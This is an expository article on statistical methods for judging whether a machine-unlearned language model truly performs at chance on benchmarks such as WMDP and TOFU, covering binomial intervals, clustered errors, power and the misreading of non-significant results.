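# Statistical tests for the claim that an unlearned model performs at chance

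## What it means to say an unlearned model performs at chance

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. It first drew interest because of privacy law, since a person with a right to have their data deleted may also want the data's influence removed from trained models. With large language models, researchers now also try to remove whole areas of knowledge, such as the biology most useful for building a weapon. They mostly use multiple-choice exams to check whether the knowledge is gone. Guessing among four options gets about 25% right, so papers often report success by saying that the model's accuracy fell to chance.

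*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares twelve unlearning methods and describes the usual set-up. Researchers choose a forget set (data whose influence they want to remove) and a retain set (data representing everything the model should keep), then train the model further on an objective that balances forgetting against retention. Strictly, the result should be compared with a second model that never saw the forget set. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a method "exact" only if its result is equivalent to that second model, and "heuristic" if it aims more loosely to remove knowledge or make the model refuse. Work on hazardous knowledge is mostly heuristic, and training a large model twice is very expensive, so the chance score of 25% stands in for the score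 the second model would have got.

### The benchmark and its scoring

Fan and colleagues describe the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, as the most popular benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first release was larger, but in April 2024 the team dropped some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse, according to the project notes that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Anyone comparing early and late scores should therefore check which version each paper used.

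The questions are proxies that cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because publishing an exam on how to build a weapon would defeat its purpose. Specialists wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU (an earlier version of the paper had a forerunner, CUT). RMU trains the model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text while keeping that activity much the same on harmless text. Li and colleagues applied it to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

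For each question the model reads a prompt with a line naming the subject, the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". It does not write anything. The evaluation software looks at the score the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and takes the highest as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions where that letter is the correct one, which *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) writes as

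ACC = (1/N) Σ 1{ŷᵢ = yᵢ}

where N is the number of questions, ŷᵢ is the model's letter on question i, yᵢ is the correct letter, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A model scored this way cannot decline to answer, which matters more for unlearned models than for ordinary ones. *Leak@$k$* (2025) reports results on the biology questions with a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5%, and a model treated with NPO, another common method, 94.2%. Standard scoring counts all of those cases as answers from A to D. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, evaluation code from the UK government, instead prompts the model to write out its answer, so the same model may well get a different score.

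There is also some disagreement about whether accuracy below chance is better than accuracy at chance. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives 25% as the chance level but still treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting. *EvoMU* (2026) scores forgetting as 1 minus accuracy, which ignores the chance level and ranks a model with 10% accuracy above one with 25%. This is odd, because a model can hardly score as low as 10% on more than a thousand questions unless something in it still tracks the right answers well enough to avoid them. Departures from chance in either direction therefore count against a claim that the model is ignorant.

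Even a true chance-level score only measures performance on multiple-choice questions, and Fan and colleagues find that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning worked. The score also doesn't show that training erased the knowledge from the model's weights. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

### Some testing vocabulary

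Suppose we toss a coin 100 times to test whether it is fair. The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the coin's true share of heads is exactly 50%. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the observed share. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of tosses. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 45 or 55 heads would not be surprising.

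The significance level is how often the tester is willing to reject a true null hypothesis. By convention it is 5%, which for 100 coin tosses means rejecting fairness at 61 or more heads, or at 39 or fewer. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If the coin really lands heads 55% of the time, a test with 100 tosses detects the bias only about one time in seven. With 1,000 tosses, the standard error falls to 1.6 percentage points, and the test detects the bias nearly nine times in ten.

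Researchers can calculate a test's power before they collect data, as *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, does. With 200 queries in each of three runs, its test has a power above 0.95 to detect a 30% relative reduction in the outcome it measures, at the 5% level and assuming a correlation of 0.7 between paired results. The power to detect a reduction is different from the power to show that a score ended up close to chance.

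When we move from coins to exams, questions replace tosses, 25% replaces 50%, and the model's true accuracy replaces the coin's long-run share of heads. The model's answer is always the highest-scoring letter, so apart from small numerical differences between computers, the same model gives the same 1,273 answers every time. The randomness comes from the choice of questions. True accuracy means accuracy over the large pool of similar questions that the experts could have written, and the benchmark is treated as a sample from that pool. This is an idealisation, since nobody drew WMDP's questions at random. But without some such assumption there is nothing to test, because the model's score on those 1,273 questions is already known.

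### Three readings of "at chance"

Taken literally, "at chance" means that true accuracy is exactly 25%. No data can prove this, because any result that fits 25% fits 25.1% almost as well. More questions narrow the range of values that fit, but never to a single value. On the biology questions, the observed score cannot equal 25%, since a quarter of 1,273 is 318.25. There is also no particular reason to expect a true accuracy of exactly 25%, because the wording of each question still affects an unlearned model's answers, and these effects need not cancel out.

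The evidence often supports only the weaker claim that the researchers looked for a departure from 25% and did not find one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely their test was to detect a departure. With few enough questions, almost any model passes, just as the 55% coin passes as fair about six times in seven when the tester stops at 100 tosses.

The useful claim is that true accuracy lies within a stated distance of 25%, say between 22% and 28%. Data can support this claim because the tester can reverse the usual null hypothesis, assuming that true accuracy lies outside the band and concluding that it lies inside only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. A small exam then makes it harder to conclude that the model performs at chance, whereas in the ordinary test it makes it easier. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level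 Class Unlearning* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, uses this kind of test with a margin of ±5 points set in advance. It notes that an ordinary test can fail to find a difference between two methods that are not meaningfully equivalent. It also says that such tests appear not to have been used before for claims of equivalence in unlearning, where authors typically judge similarity by eye. The paper compares methods with each other rather than a model with 25%, but the same logic applies.

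Li and colleagues describe RMU's results on two of their models as "near random accuracy", and one of those scores is 31.2% on biology. "Near" suggests that accuracy is within some distance of chance, but the phrase doesn't specify the distance, so we can't tell from it whether a score 6.2 points above chance qualifies.

### From a score to a share of known questions

A rough conversion makes the 6.2 points easier to judge. Suppose the model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions, gets all of those right, and guesses uniformly among the four options on the rest. Then

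accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k

and therefore

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

The known share, k, is a third larger than the gap between the score and 25%, because guessing would have got a quarter of the known questions right anyway. A score of 31.2% gives k = 0.062/0.75, or about 8%, which is about 105 of the 1,273 biology questions. Before unlearning, the same model scored 63.7%, which gives a k of about 52%, or about 657 questions. On this reading, RMU removed most of what the model could show on the exam, but the small amount left is hard to call zero.

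All this rests on the assumption of uniform guessing. A slightly weaker condition would do, namely that the model picks the right letter a quarter of the time on questions it does not know. A model that always answers D when in doubt satisfies it, provided that D is correct for a quarter of those questions, which in turn requires a properly shuffled answer key. (WMDP's team had to correct a fault in the shuffling of the cybersecurity options in March 2024, according to the notes on Ecosyste.ms.)

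Partial knowledge is a bigger problem for the formula. A model that can rule out one wrong option guesses among three and is right a third of the time. If it could do this on 74% of the biology questions, and knew no answer outright, it would also score 31.2%. The same score could therefore come from knowing about 105 answers or from ruling out one wrong option on about 950 questions. Some questions may also be answerable without any knowledge of the subject. The known share is best read as the score expressed in more familiar units, and it stops making sense for scores below 25%, where k is negative.

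An unlearned model can have a known share above zero even if the method did what its designers intended. *The WMDP Benchmark* comes with a forget corpus, a body of research papers and code-related text for the unlearning method to train on, and the usual expectation is that a model trained without that corpus would score close to 25%. *SHRED* (2026) tests this by searching the corpus for the longer keywords from each correct answer. At least one keyword turned up for 92.9% of the biology questions but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. The paper acknowledges that this check is shallow, and a shared keyword is neither necessary nor sufficient for shared knowledge. Still, the result makes it likely that a model that had never seen the corpus would know a fair number of the answers from elsewhere. If so, 25% is a poor estimate of that model's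 score, at least in cybersecurity.

### One checkpoint or a method

A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights. The claims "This checkpoint scores within 3 points of chance" and "RMU brings models to within 3 points of chance" need different data. Testing the claim about the checkpoint takes only a large enough set of suitable questions, but testing the claim about the method takes several unlearning runs, because each run is partly random. RMU, for example, starts by drawing a random vector and steers the model's activity on hazardous text towards it throughout training. A different draw gives a different checkpoint, which may score differently. Li and colleagues report RMU on three base models, but these are single runs on different models, so we can learn little from them about how much the score would vary if one were repeated.

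The size of this variation in WMDP scores has to be measured. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points on the outcome measure. That figure comes from small-image classification and may not carry over to language models. If the standard deviation for WMDP scores were 3.5 points, this variation alone would give the average of three runs a standard error of about 2 points, and the average of ten runs about 1.1 points, regardless of how many questions the exam had.

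That paper also counts its evidence in a way worth copying. It unlearned each of ten image classes under three seeds, for thirty runs per condition, then averaged over the seeds before testing, which gave a sample size of ten. Treating all thirty runs as independent would have overstated the evidence, because runs on the same class resemble one another.

Choosing which checkpoint to publish can also make a benchmark score misleadingly low. Unlearning methods have settings to tune, and Li and colleagues searched over the layer to alter, the number of training updates and the weight on preserving harmless knowledge. If a team trains twenty checkpoints and publishes the one with the lowest benchmark score, that score is partly luck, and the checkpoint would probably score higher on new questions.

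## Confidence intervals for a multiple-choice score

A published score comes from one checkpoint on one set of questions. A confidence interval puts a range around that score. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, produces ranges containing the true accuracy 95% of the time. To define a repetition, we have to decide what to treat as random, which isn't obvious when the model has already answered every question in the benchmark.

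### What varies when the model has answered everything

Under WMDP's standard scoring, only the choice of questions is random. If the evaluation software instead draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities, the score also varies somewhat between runs on the same questions.

One can object that a score on a complete benchmark has no sampling error, just as a count of every household in a village has no margin of error. The usual formula for a sample of n from a finite population of N multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which is zero when n = N. On this view, the Zephyr-7B model treated with RMU answered 397 of 1,273 biology questions correctly, or 31.2%, and no interval is needed.

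This is correct if the claim is only about those 1,273 public questions, but the concern is the knowledge behind them, and the design of the WMDP study depends on this wider reading. Li and colleagues did not give the unlearning method access to the questions, because they wanted it to generalise to hazardous knowledge it had not trained on. They also tested models before and after CUT on a private set of more dangerous biology questions, and found accuracy similar to that on WMDP both times. When a claim extends beyond the benchmark, even the full set of questions is a sample, so the choice of questions is a source of error.

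Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this the basis for the statistics of language-model evaluations. He calls the pool of possible questions a "super-population", treats the exam as independent draws from it, and splits the score on question i into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of a single attempt. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the overall score is then

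(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n

where Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and E[σᵢ²] is the average variance due to guessing.

When each answer is either right or wrong, the total variance depends only on the true accuracy p, not on how the variance divides between guessing and the choice of questions. If x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, the guessing part is the average of x(1 − x), which is p minus the average of x². The question part is the average of x², minus p², so the two parts add up to p(1 − p). For a model that guesses afresh on every question and has a one-in-four chance of being right on each, all of the variance comes from guessing. For a model that always gives the same answers and gets a quarter of the pool right, all of it comes from the choice of questions. With 1,273 questions, both have a standard error of √(0.25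 × 0.75/1,273), or 1.21 percentage points. This is why the ordinary binomial formula also works for a deterministic model.

If we ran the exam again with the same questions, the guesser's score would vary by about 1.2 points from run to run, and the other model's score would stay the same. Repeating the exam therefore reduces the error from guessing but not the error from the choice of questions.

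If a model always answers D and the benchmark's makers placed the correct options at random, that placement is enough to make the score random, so we don't need to imagine that the questions were drawn from a larger pool. This doesn't hold for a model that responds to the wording of the options, because it may pick the same option even when that option is moved to another letter.

The interval accounts for random variation in which questions the experts wrote, but not for any consistent difference between those questions and the knowledge of interest. WMDP deliberately excludes sensitive questions, so the interval at best describes accuracy on questions considered suitable to publish. The private set provides some evidence that this exclusion matters little in biology, but that evidence comes from CUT rather than RMU, and the comparison behind "similar accuracy" needs its own interval.

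### Three binomial intervals

If the questions are independent draws, the number of correct answers X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n questions the model gets right. The observed score is p̂ = x/n. There are several ways to turn it into an interval for p. Below, z = 1.96, the value that leaves 2.5% in each tail of the normal curve.

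The **Wald interval** is the one most people learn first:

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal curve. Miller recommends it for right-or-wrong scores. However, it estimates the standard error from the observed score, so when a model scores low by luck, the estimated standard error is also too low and the interval is too narrow. For 0 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 questions cannot establish that the model's true accuracy is exactly 0%.

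The **Wilson interval** asks which true accuracies would make the observed score unsurprising. It keeps every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, and it calculates the standard error from p instead of from p̂. Solving for the two end points gives

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 out of 50, this runs from 0% to 7.1%. The Wilson interval also agrees exactly with the usual test against chance,

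z = (p̂ − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75/n),

in the sense that it excludes 25% whenever this z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and not otherwise. The Wald interval and the test can disagree.

The Wilson interval is still an approximation, and it can fail badly when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. With 20 questions and a true rate just under 0.9%, the interval contains that rate only about 84% of the time, because a single correct answer puts the whole interval above it. This matters when measuring how often a model writes out a dangerous answer unprompted, but hardly matters when the true rate is 25%.

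The **Clopper-Pearson interval** avoids the normal curve and uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Its lower end is the p at which x or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the p at which x or fewer would:

Σⱼ₌ₓⁿ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025 at the lower end

Σⱼ₌₀ˣ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025 at the upper end

If x is 0, the lower end is 0, and if x is n, the upper end is 1. Under the binomial model, this interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is. However, it is usually wider than 95% coverage requires. This makes it harder to show that a score is close to chance, because a wider interval is harder to fit inside any given band.

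The differences between the intervals show up in small categories, such as the 20 questions in WMDP's cybersecurity set on reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker gathers information about a target. Suppose a model gets 2 of them right. A pure guesser would do that badly or worse about 9% of the time, so the result is not strong evidence that the model differs from chance. The table below gives the three intervals for this case and for RMU's biology score. The last column shows how often each interval would contain the true accuracy if a model with a true accuracy of 25% took many 20-question exams.

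| Interval | 2 correct of 20 | 397 correct of 1,273 | Actual coverage, 20 questions at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −3.1% to 23.1% | 28.6% to 33.7% | 89.5% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% | 28.7% to 33.8% | 93.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.2% to 31.7% | 28.6% to 33.8% | 96.2% |

On 20 questions, the Wald interval includes impossible negative accuracies and excludes 25%, so we would conclude that the model does worse than chance. The choice of interval barely matters on 1,273 questions.

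This fits the argument of Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem). They accept methods based on the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but find that these methods usually give error bars that are far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks. Below "a few hundred" questions, they recommend other frequentist methods or Bayesian ones, which start from a prior distribution over the true accuracy and update it with the results. Miller seems less concerned about small benchmarks. In one illustration, he uses the theorem to calculate a standard error for a coding benchmark with 164 problems, which is small enough for Bowyer and colleagues' warning to apply. There is little conflict, though, since he also suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions.

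A Wald interval is adequate for the whole biology or cybersecurity set but a poor choice for most subcategories, such as the 228 biology questions on dual-use virology or the 135 on expanding access to pathogens. The Wilson interval takes one more line of code and agrees with the test against 25%, so there is little reason not to use it everywhere.

### The 2024 scores with intervals

Li and colleagues published their scores in 2024, but later papers still use those for RMU as a reference point, so their precision matters. The early version of the paper, which tested CUT, had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. It reported scores of 29.3% on biology and 24.9% on cybersecurity. The Wilson intervals below are calculated from the published percentages, so rounding could shift the last digit.

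| Checkpoint | Subject | Questions | Score | 95% interval | z against 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | Biology | 1,273 | 31.2% | 28.7% to 33.8% | 5.1 |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 28.2% | 26.3% to 30.2% | 3.3 |
| RMU, Yi-34B | Biology | 1,273 | 30.7% | 28.2% to 33.3% | 4.7 |
| RMU, Yi-34B | Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 29.0% | 27.0% to 31.0% | 4.1 |
| RMU, Mixtral-8x7B | Biology | 1,273 | 34.0% | 31.4% to 36.6% | 7.4 |
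| RMU, Mixtral-8x7B | Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 30.8% | 28.8% to 32.9% | 6.0 |
| CUT, early version | Biology | 1,520 | 29.3% | 27.1% to 31.6% | 3.9 |
| CUT, early version | Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 24.9% | 23.1% to 26.7% | −0.1 |

All six RMU intervals lie above 25%. For Zephyr-7B on biology, the score is 6.2 points above chance and the standard error at chance is 1.21 points, which gives a z of about 5.1. A model whose true accuracy was 25% would score that far from 25% less than once in a million exams. The cybersecurity score is closer to chance, with a z of 3.3, a gap that such a model would show in about one in a thousand exams. Testing six scores makes a false positive more likely, but even a strict correction raises the z threshold only from 1.96 to about 2.6.

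So these models were not exactly at chance, if we can treat the questions as independent. We can't tell from the intervals alone whether the models were close enough to chance. That requires an equivalence test with a margin.

A confidence interval for accuracy converts directly into one for the known share. For Zephyr-7B on biology, an accuracy interval of 28.7% to 33.8% gives a known share of about 5% to 12%, or about 63 to 149 known answers on an exam of 1,273 questions. The earlier estimate of 105 is therefore quite uncertain, since the upper end of this range is more than twice the lower end.

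CUT's cybersecurity score is the only one in the table consistent with a true accuracy of 25%. Its score of 24.9% is about 554 correct answers out of 2,225, and guessing would average 556.25. But the confidence interval extends up to 26.7%, so the model could still know the answers to about 2% of the questions, or about 50, and guess on the rest.

This 24.9% and RMU's 28.2% come from different question sets, so they can't show that the final method was worse at removing cybersecurity knowledge. The later set has 238 fewer cybersecurity questions, and the team had corrected the shuffling of the answer options in the meantime. Li and colleagues describe RMU as a simplification that keeps CUT's performance. A fair comparison would run both checkpoints on the same questions and analyse the difference question by question, which Miller recommends for any two models. If the models tend to get the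 same questions right, much of the error from the choice of questions cancels out.

### Using the probabilities behind the letters

The biology interval is about 5 points wide. More questions would narrow it, but they are expensive when specialists have to write them. Miller points out that evaluators can often get a more precise estimate from the questions they already have. Instead of scoring each question 1 or 0, the evaluator can score it by the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter, and average those probabilities across questions. (With four options, the evaluator would first rescale the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1.)

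Picking the top letter discards information and can add variance. In one of Miller's examples, the model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Scoring each question by that probability gives a variance of 1/12 per question. If the model always gives its likelier answer, every score becomes 0 or 1 and the variance triples to 1/4. In another example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, choosing the likelier answer also raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

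The gain in precision could be large for an unlearned model, because a model with little knowledge of the answer may put about 25% on every letter. Suppose the probability on the correct letter averages 25% over the 1,273 biology questions, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is then 10/√1,273, or 0.28 points, and the interval is 25% plus or minus 0.55 points. Top-letter scoring of the same model would give plus or minus 2.4 points, and would need nearly 19 times as many questions to match the narrower interval. The 10-point standard deviation is an assumption, but anyone with access to the model's probabilities could measure the actual value.

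The probability score instead estimates how often the model would be right if it drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. A model that puts 28% on the correct letter and 24% on each of the other three, on every question, has a probability score of 28%, close to the 25% expected by chance, but a top-letter accuracy of 100%. Anyone who can see the probabilities, or who takes the model's most likely answer each time, can recover the whole answer key. A low probability score with a narrow interval is therefore weak evidence of ignorance unless top-letter accuracy is also low, and a careful paper would report both.

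### Questions written from the same source

All three binomial intervals treat each question as a separate piece of evidence. But Li and colleagues generated biology questions from research papers on PubMed, a public index of biomedical literature. If several questions came from one paper, a model may get all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it has retained that paper's content. Ten questions from one paper then provide less evidence than ten questions from ten papers. Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster, and the three intervals are too narrow when scores within a cluster tend to agree.

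The correction that Miller takes over from the social sciences starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

Here s_{i,c} is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall score. If the model gets two questions from one paper both right or both wrong, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and the standard error grows. If it gets only one of them right, the product is negative and the standard error shrinks. If these products sum to zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary standard error.

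Take an exam with 12 questions, three from each of four papers. The model gets all three right on paper A, one right on paper B, and none on papers C and D. Its score is 4/12, or 33.3%. The ordinary variance is (1/3)(2/3)/12 = 0.0185, so the ordinary standard error is 13.6 points. Each correct answer lies 2/3 above the average and each wrong answer 1/3 below it. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so three questions give six products per paper:

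| Paper | Scores | Sum of the six products |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 6 × 4/9 = 2.67 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 4 × (−2/9) + 2 × 1/9 = −0.67 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 6 × 1/9 = 0.67 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 6 × 1/9 = 0.67 |

The products add up to 3.33. Dividing by 12² gives 0.0231, and adding the ordinary variance gives 0.0417. The square root is 20.4 points, so the interval should be one and a half times as wide as the ordinary one. (Nobody should use the formula on four papers in practice. It needs many clusters for the same reason that the Wald interval needs many questions.)

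The correction can be large on real benchmarks. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 math problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

An increase like the one on DROP would bring 25% inside both of the Zephyr-7B intervals. The biology interval reaches 25% if its standard error grows by a factor of about 2.4. For the cybersecurity interval, the factor is about 1.6, which is less than the increase on MGSM. We can't calculate the correction for WMDP because the description of the biology corpus does not give the number of questions per paper, but we can estimate how strong the clustering would have to be to have this effect.

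If each source contributes m questions, and the scores of two questions from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If Zephyr-7B remembered about 8% of the papers completely and guessed independently on everything else, that would produce its score of 31.2% and a ρ of about 0.2. With five questions per paper, the factor is √1.8, or about 1.34. The 1,273 questions are then equivalent to about 707 independent ones, and the Wilson interval widens to between 27.9% and 34.7%, which is still well above 25%. The interval would include 25% only if there were about 26 or more questions per paper. For cybersecurity, the same reasoning gives about 15 questions per source.

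The biology result therefore probably holds under any plausible clustering by paper. I would be less confident about the cybersecurity result if many questions referred to the same program or the same recording of network traffic. This is possible, since the set has 300 questions on reviewing functions in code and 298 on dissecting network packets. Sharing a category does not by itself make questions a cluster, though. If a new version of the exam would have the same categories in the same proportions, differences between categories do not add to the uncertainty.

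Repeated trials cause the same problem in other evaluations. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have AI agents complete psychology experiments in a web browser, where each response can depend on earlier ones. They run their tests of proportions at a reduced "effective" sample size, as the calculation above does when it replaces 1,273 questions with 707. Several answers to one WMDP question, whether from reruns or different option orders, also form a cluster. An evaluator who asks each biology question ten times has 12,730 answers but still only 1,273 questions, and Miller warns against calculating a standard error as if all the answers were independent.

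Benchmark makers could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing a source label for each question. Anyone with a model's question-by-question results could then calculate the clustered standard error in a few lines of code. Miller suggests that papers report the number of clusters next to the number of questions, so readers can see how much independent evidence supports a score.

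## Why a non-significant difference from chance is not evidence of chance

The usual test against chance, or difference test, rejects 25% for every one of the 2024 scores except CUT's 24.9% on cybersecurity. It is tempting to conclude that CUT brought the model to chance. Written out, the argument is:

1. If true accuracy is 25%, the test will probably not reject 25%.
2. The test did not reject 25%.
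3. Therefore, true accuracy is 25%.

The first premise is true by design, since a test at the 5% level fails to reject a true null hypothesis about 95% of the time. The second is the observed result. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the test may also be unlikely to reject 25% when the model's true accuracy is different.

A non-significant result is evidence of chance performance only if the test would probably have rejected 25% had true accuracy been meaningfully different. This depends on the test's power, and therefore heavily on the number of questions. The condition holds fairly well for CUT, because with 2,225 questions the test would detect a true accuracy of 28% about nine times in ten. Even then, the result supports the conclusion that accuracy is probably below 28%, not that it is 25%.

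Medical researchers have made this mistake for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" because it found no significant difference between treatments. In a survey they cite, only 30% of 71 such trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference. Another trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that 1,800 were needed. If the treatments had differed by the amount that mattered to doctors, the trial would have had about a 5% chance of reaching significance, roughly the same as if they had not differed. Its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

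Nine years after this warning, the same journal ran an editorial by Alderson (2004) under the same title. Altman and Bland (2004) pointed out in a letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, that papers in that issue had ignored the advice.

### An exam with 100 questions

Suppose an unlearned model answers 25 of 100 four-option questions correctly, exactly the score expected from guessing. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its accuracy runs from about 17% to 35%. At the upper end, the model would know the answers to about 13% of the questions and guess on the rest.

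The exact two-sided test that matches this interval rejects an accuracy of 25% if the model gets 35 or more questions right, or 16 or fewer. A model that still knows about 11% of the answers has a true accuracy of 33%, and the test fails to detect that knowledge 63% of the time. The z test from the previous section also rejects at 34, and fails to detect it 55% of the time.

The next table gives the probability of passing, meaning that the exact test does not reject 25%, for exams of different lengths.

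| Questions | True accuracy 25% | True accuracy 28% | True accuracy 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| 50 | 97% | 95% | 82% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% | 63% |
| 200 | 96% | 85% | 30% |
| 500 | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 1,273 | 96% | 33% | under 0.1% |

A model that really is at chance passes about 96% of the time, however long the exam is. Shortening the exam therefore barely changes that model's pass rate, but it greatly raises the pass rate of a model that can still answer some questions without guessing. In most research, a small sample makes success less likely, because success means a significant result. Here success means finding no difference, so a team that tests its model on 50 questions is more likely to be able to claim success than a team that uses 1,273.

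This can happen without any bad intent, for example when a paper reports results by category. If a model with a true accuracy of 31.2%, RMU's biology score on Zephyr-7B, took a dozen separate 100-question exams, about nine of them would show no significant difference from 25%. A single test on all 1,200 questions would almost certainly reject 25%. Altman and Bland describe a similar case in medicine. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The many non-significant results delayed recognition of the treatment's value.

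Passing is some evidence that a model performs at chance. Suppose we think it equally likely beforehand that its true accuracy is 25% (chance) or 33%. A model with 25% accuracy passes a 100-question exam 96% of the time, and one with 33% accuracy passes 63% of the time, so a pass raises the probability of 25% from 50% to about 60%. A pass on a 500-question exam would raise it to about 97%. If the alternative is 28% instead of 33%, though, a pass on 500 questions raises it only to about 59%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the size of the exam and on the departure from chance that we want to rule out.

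The score also provides more information than whether the test was significant. Exactly 25 correct answers out of 100 are about 4.6 times as probable at a true accuracy of 25% as at 33%, whereas a non-significant result is only about 1.5 times as probable. A paper that reports "not significantly different from chance" without the score and the number of questions leaves out most of its evidence.

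### Benchmarks that reward non-rejection

Some unlearning benchmarks use metrics that rely on the same inference from "no significant difference" to "no difference". They compare the unlearned model with a clean model that never saw the forget set, which is a stricter comparison than checking its accuracy against 25%.

The best-known example comes from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained models on the resulting 4,000 pairs. The unlearning task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which makes forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions. For each question, the benchmark calculates a truth ratio:

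truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a paraphrased correct answer)

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows an author tends to have low truth ratios on questions about that author. The benchmark calculates the ratios for the unlearned model and for a "retain model", which trained on everything except the forget set, and compares the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

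The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of questions on which each model's truth ratio is x or less. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two models' shares over all values of x. A D of 0.2 means that the shares differ by 20 percentage points at some value of x. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value the "forget quality", and higher is better.

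With n questions for each model, the formula in TOFU's appendix reduces to the approximation in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026):

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

The same gap therefore gives a higher forget quality when there are fewer questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 on the 40-question set, 0.0007 on the 200-question set and 0.0000002 on the 400-question set. To pass at the usual threshold of 0.05, an unlearned model's gap must be below roughly 0.30 on the smallest set and below 0.10 on the largest.

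TOFU's own checks include a model that was trained on all the authors and never underwent unlearning. Its p-value is about 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 400-question set and 0.0005 on the 40-question set. These p-values imply a gap from the retain model of about 0.33 on the large set and 0.45 on the small one. The model's forget quality is therefore fifteen orders of magnitude better on the small set, even though it differs more from the retain model there. Differences in forget quality across the three sets largely reflect the sizes of the sets.

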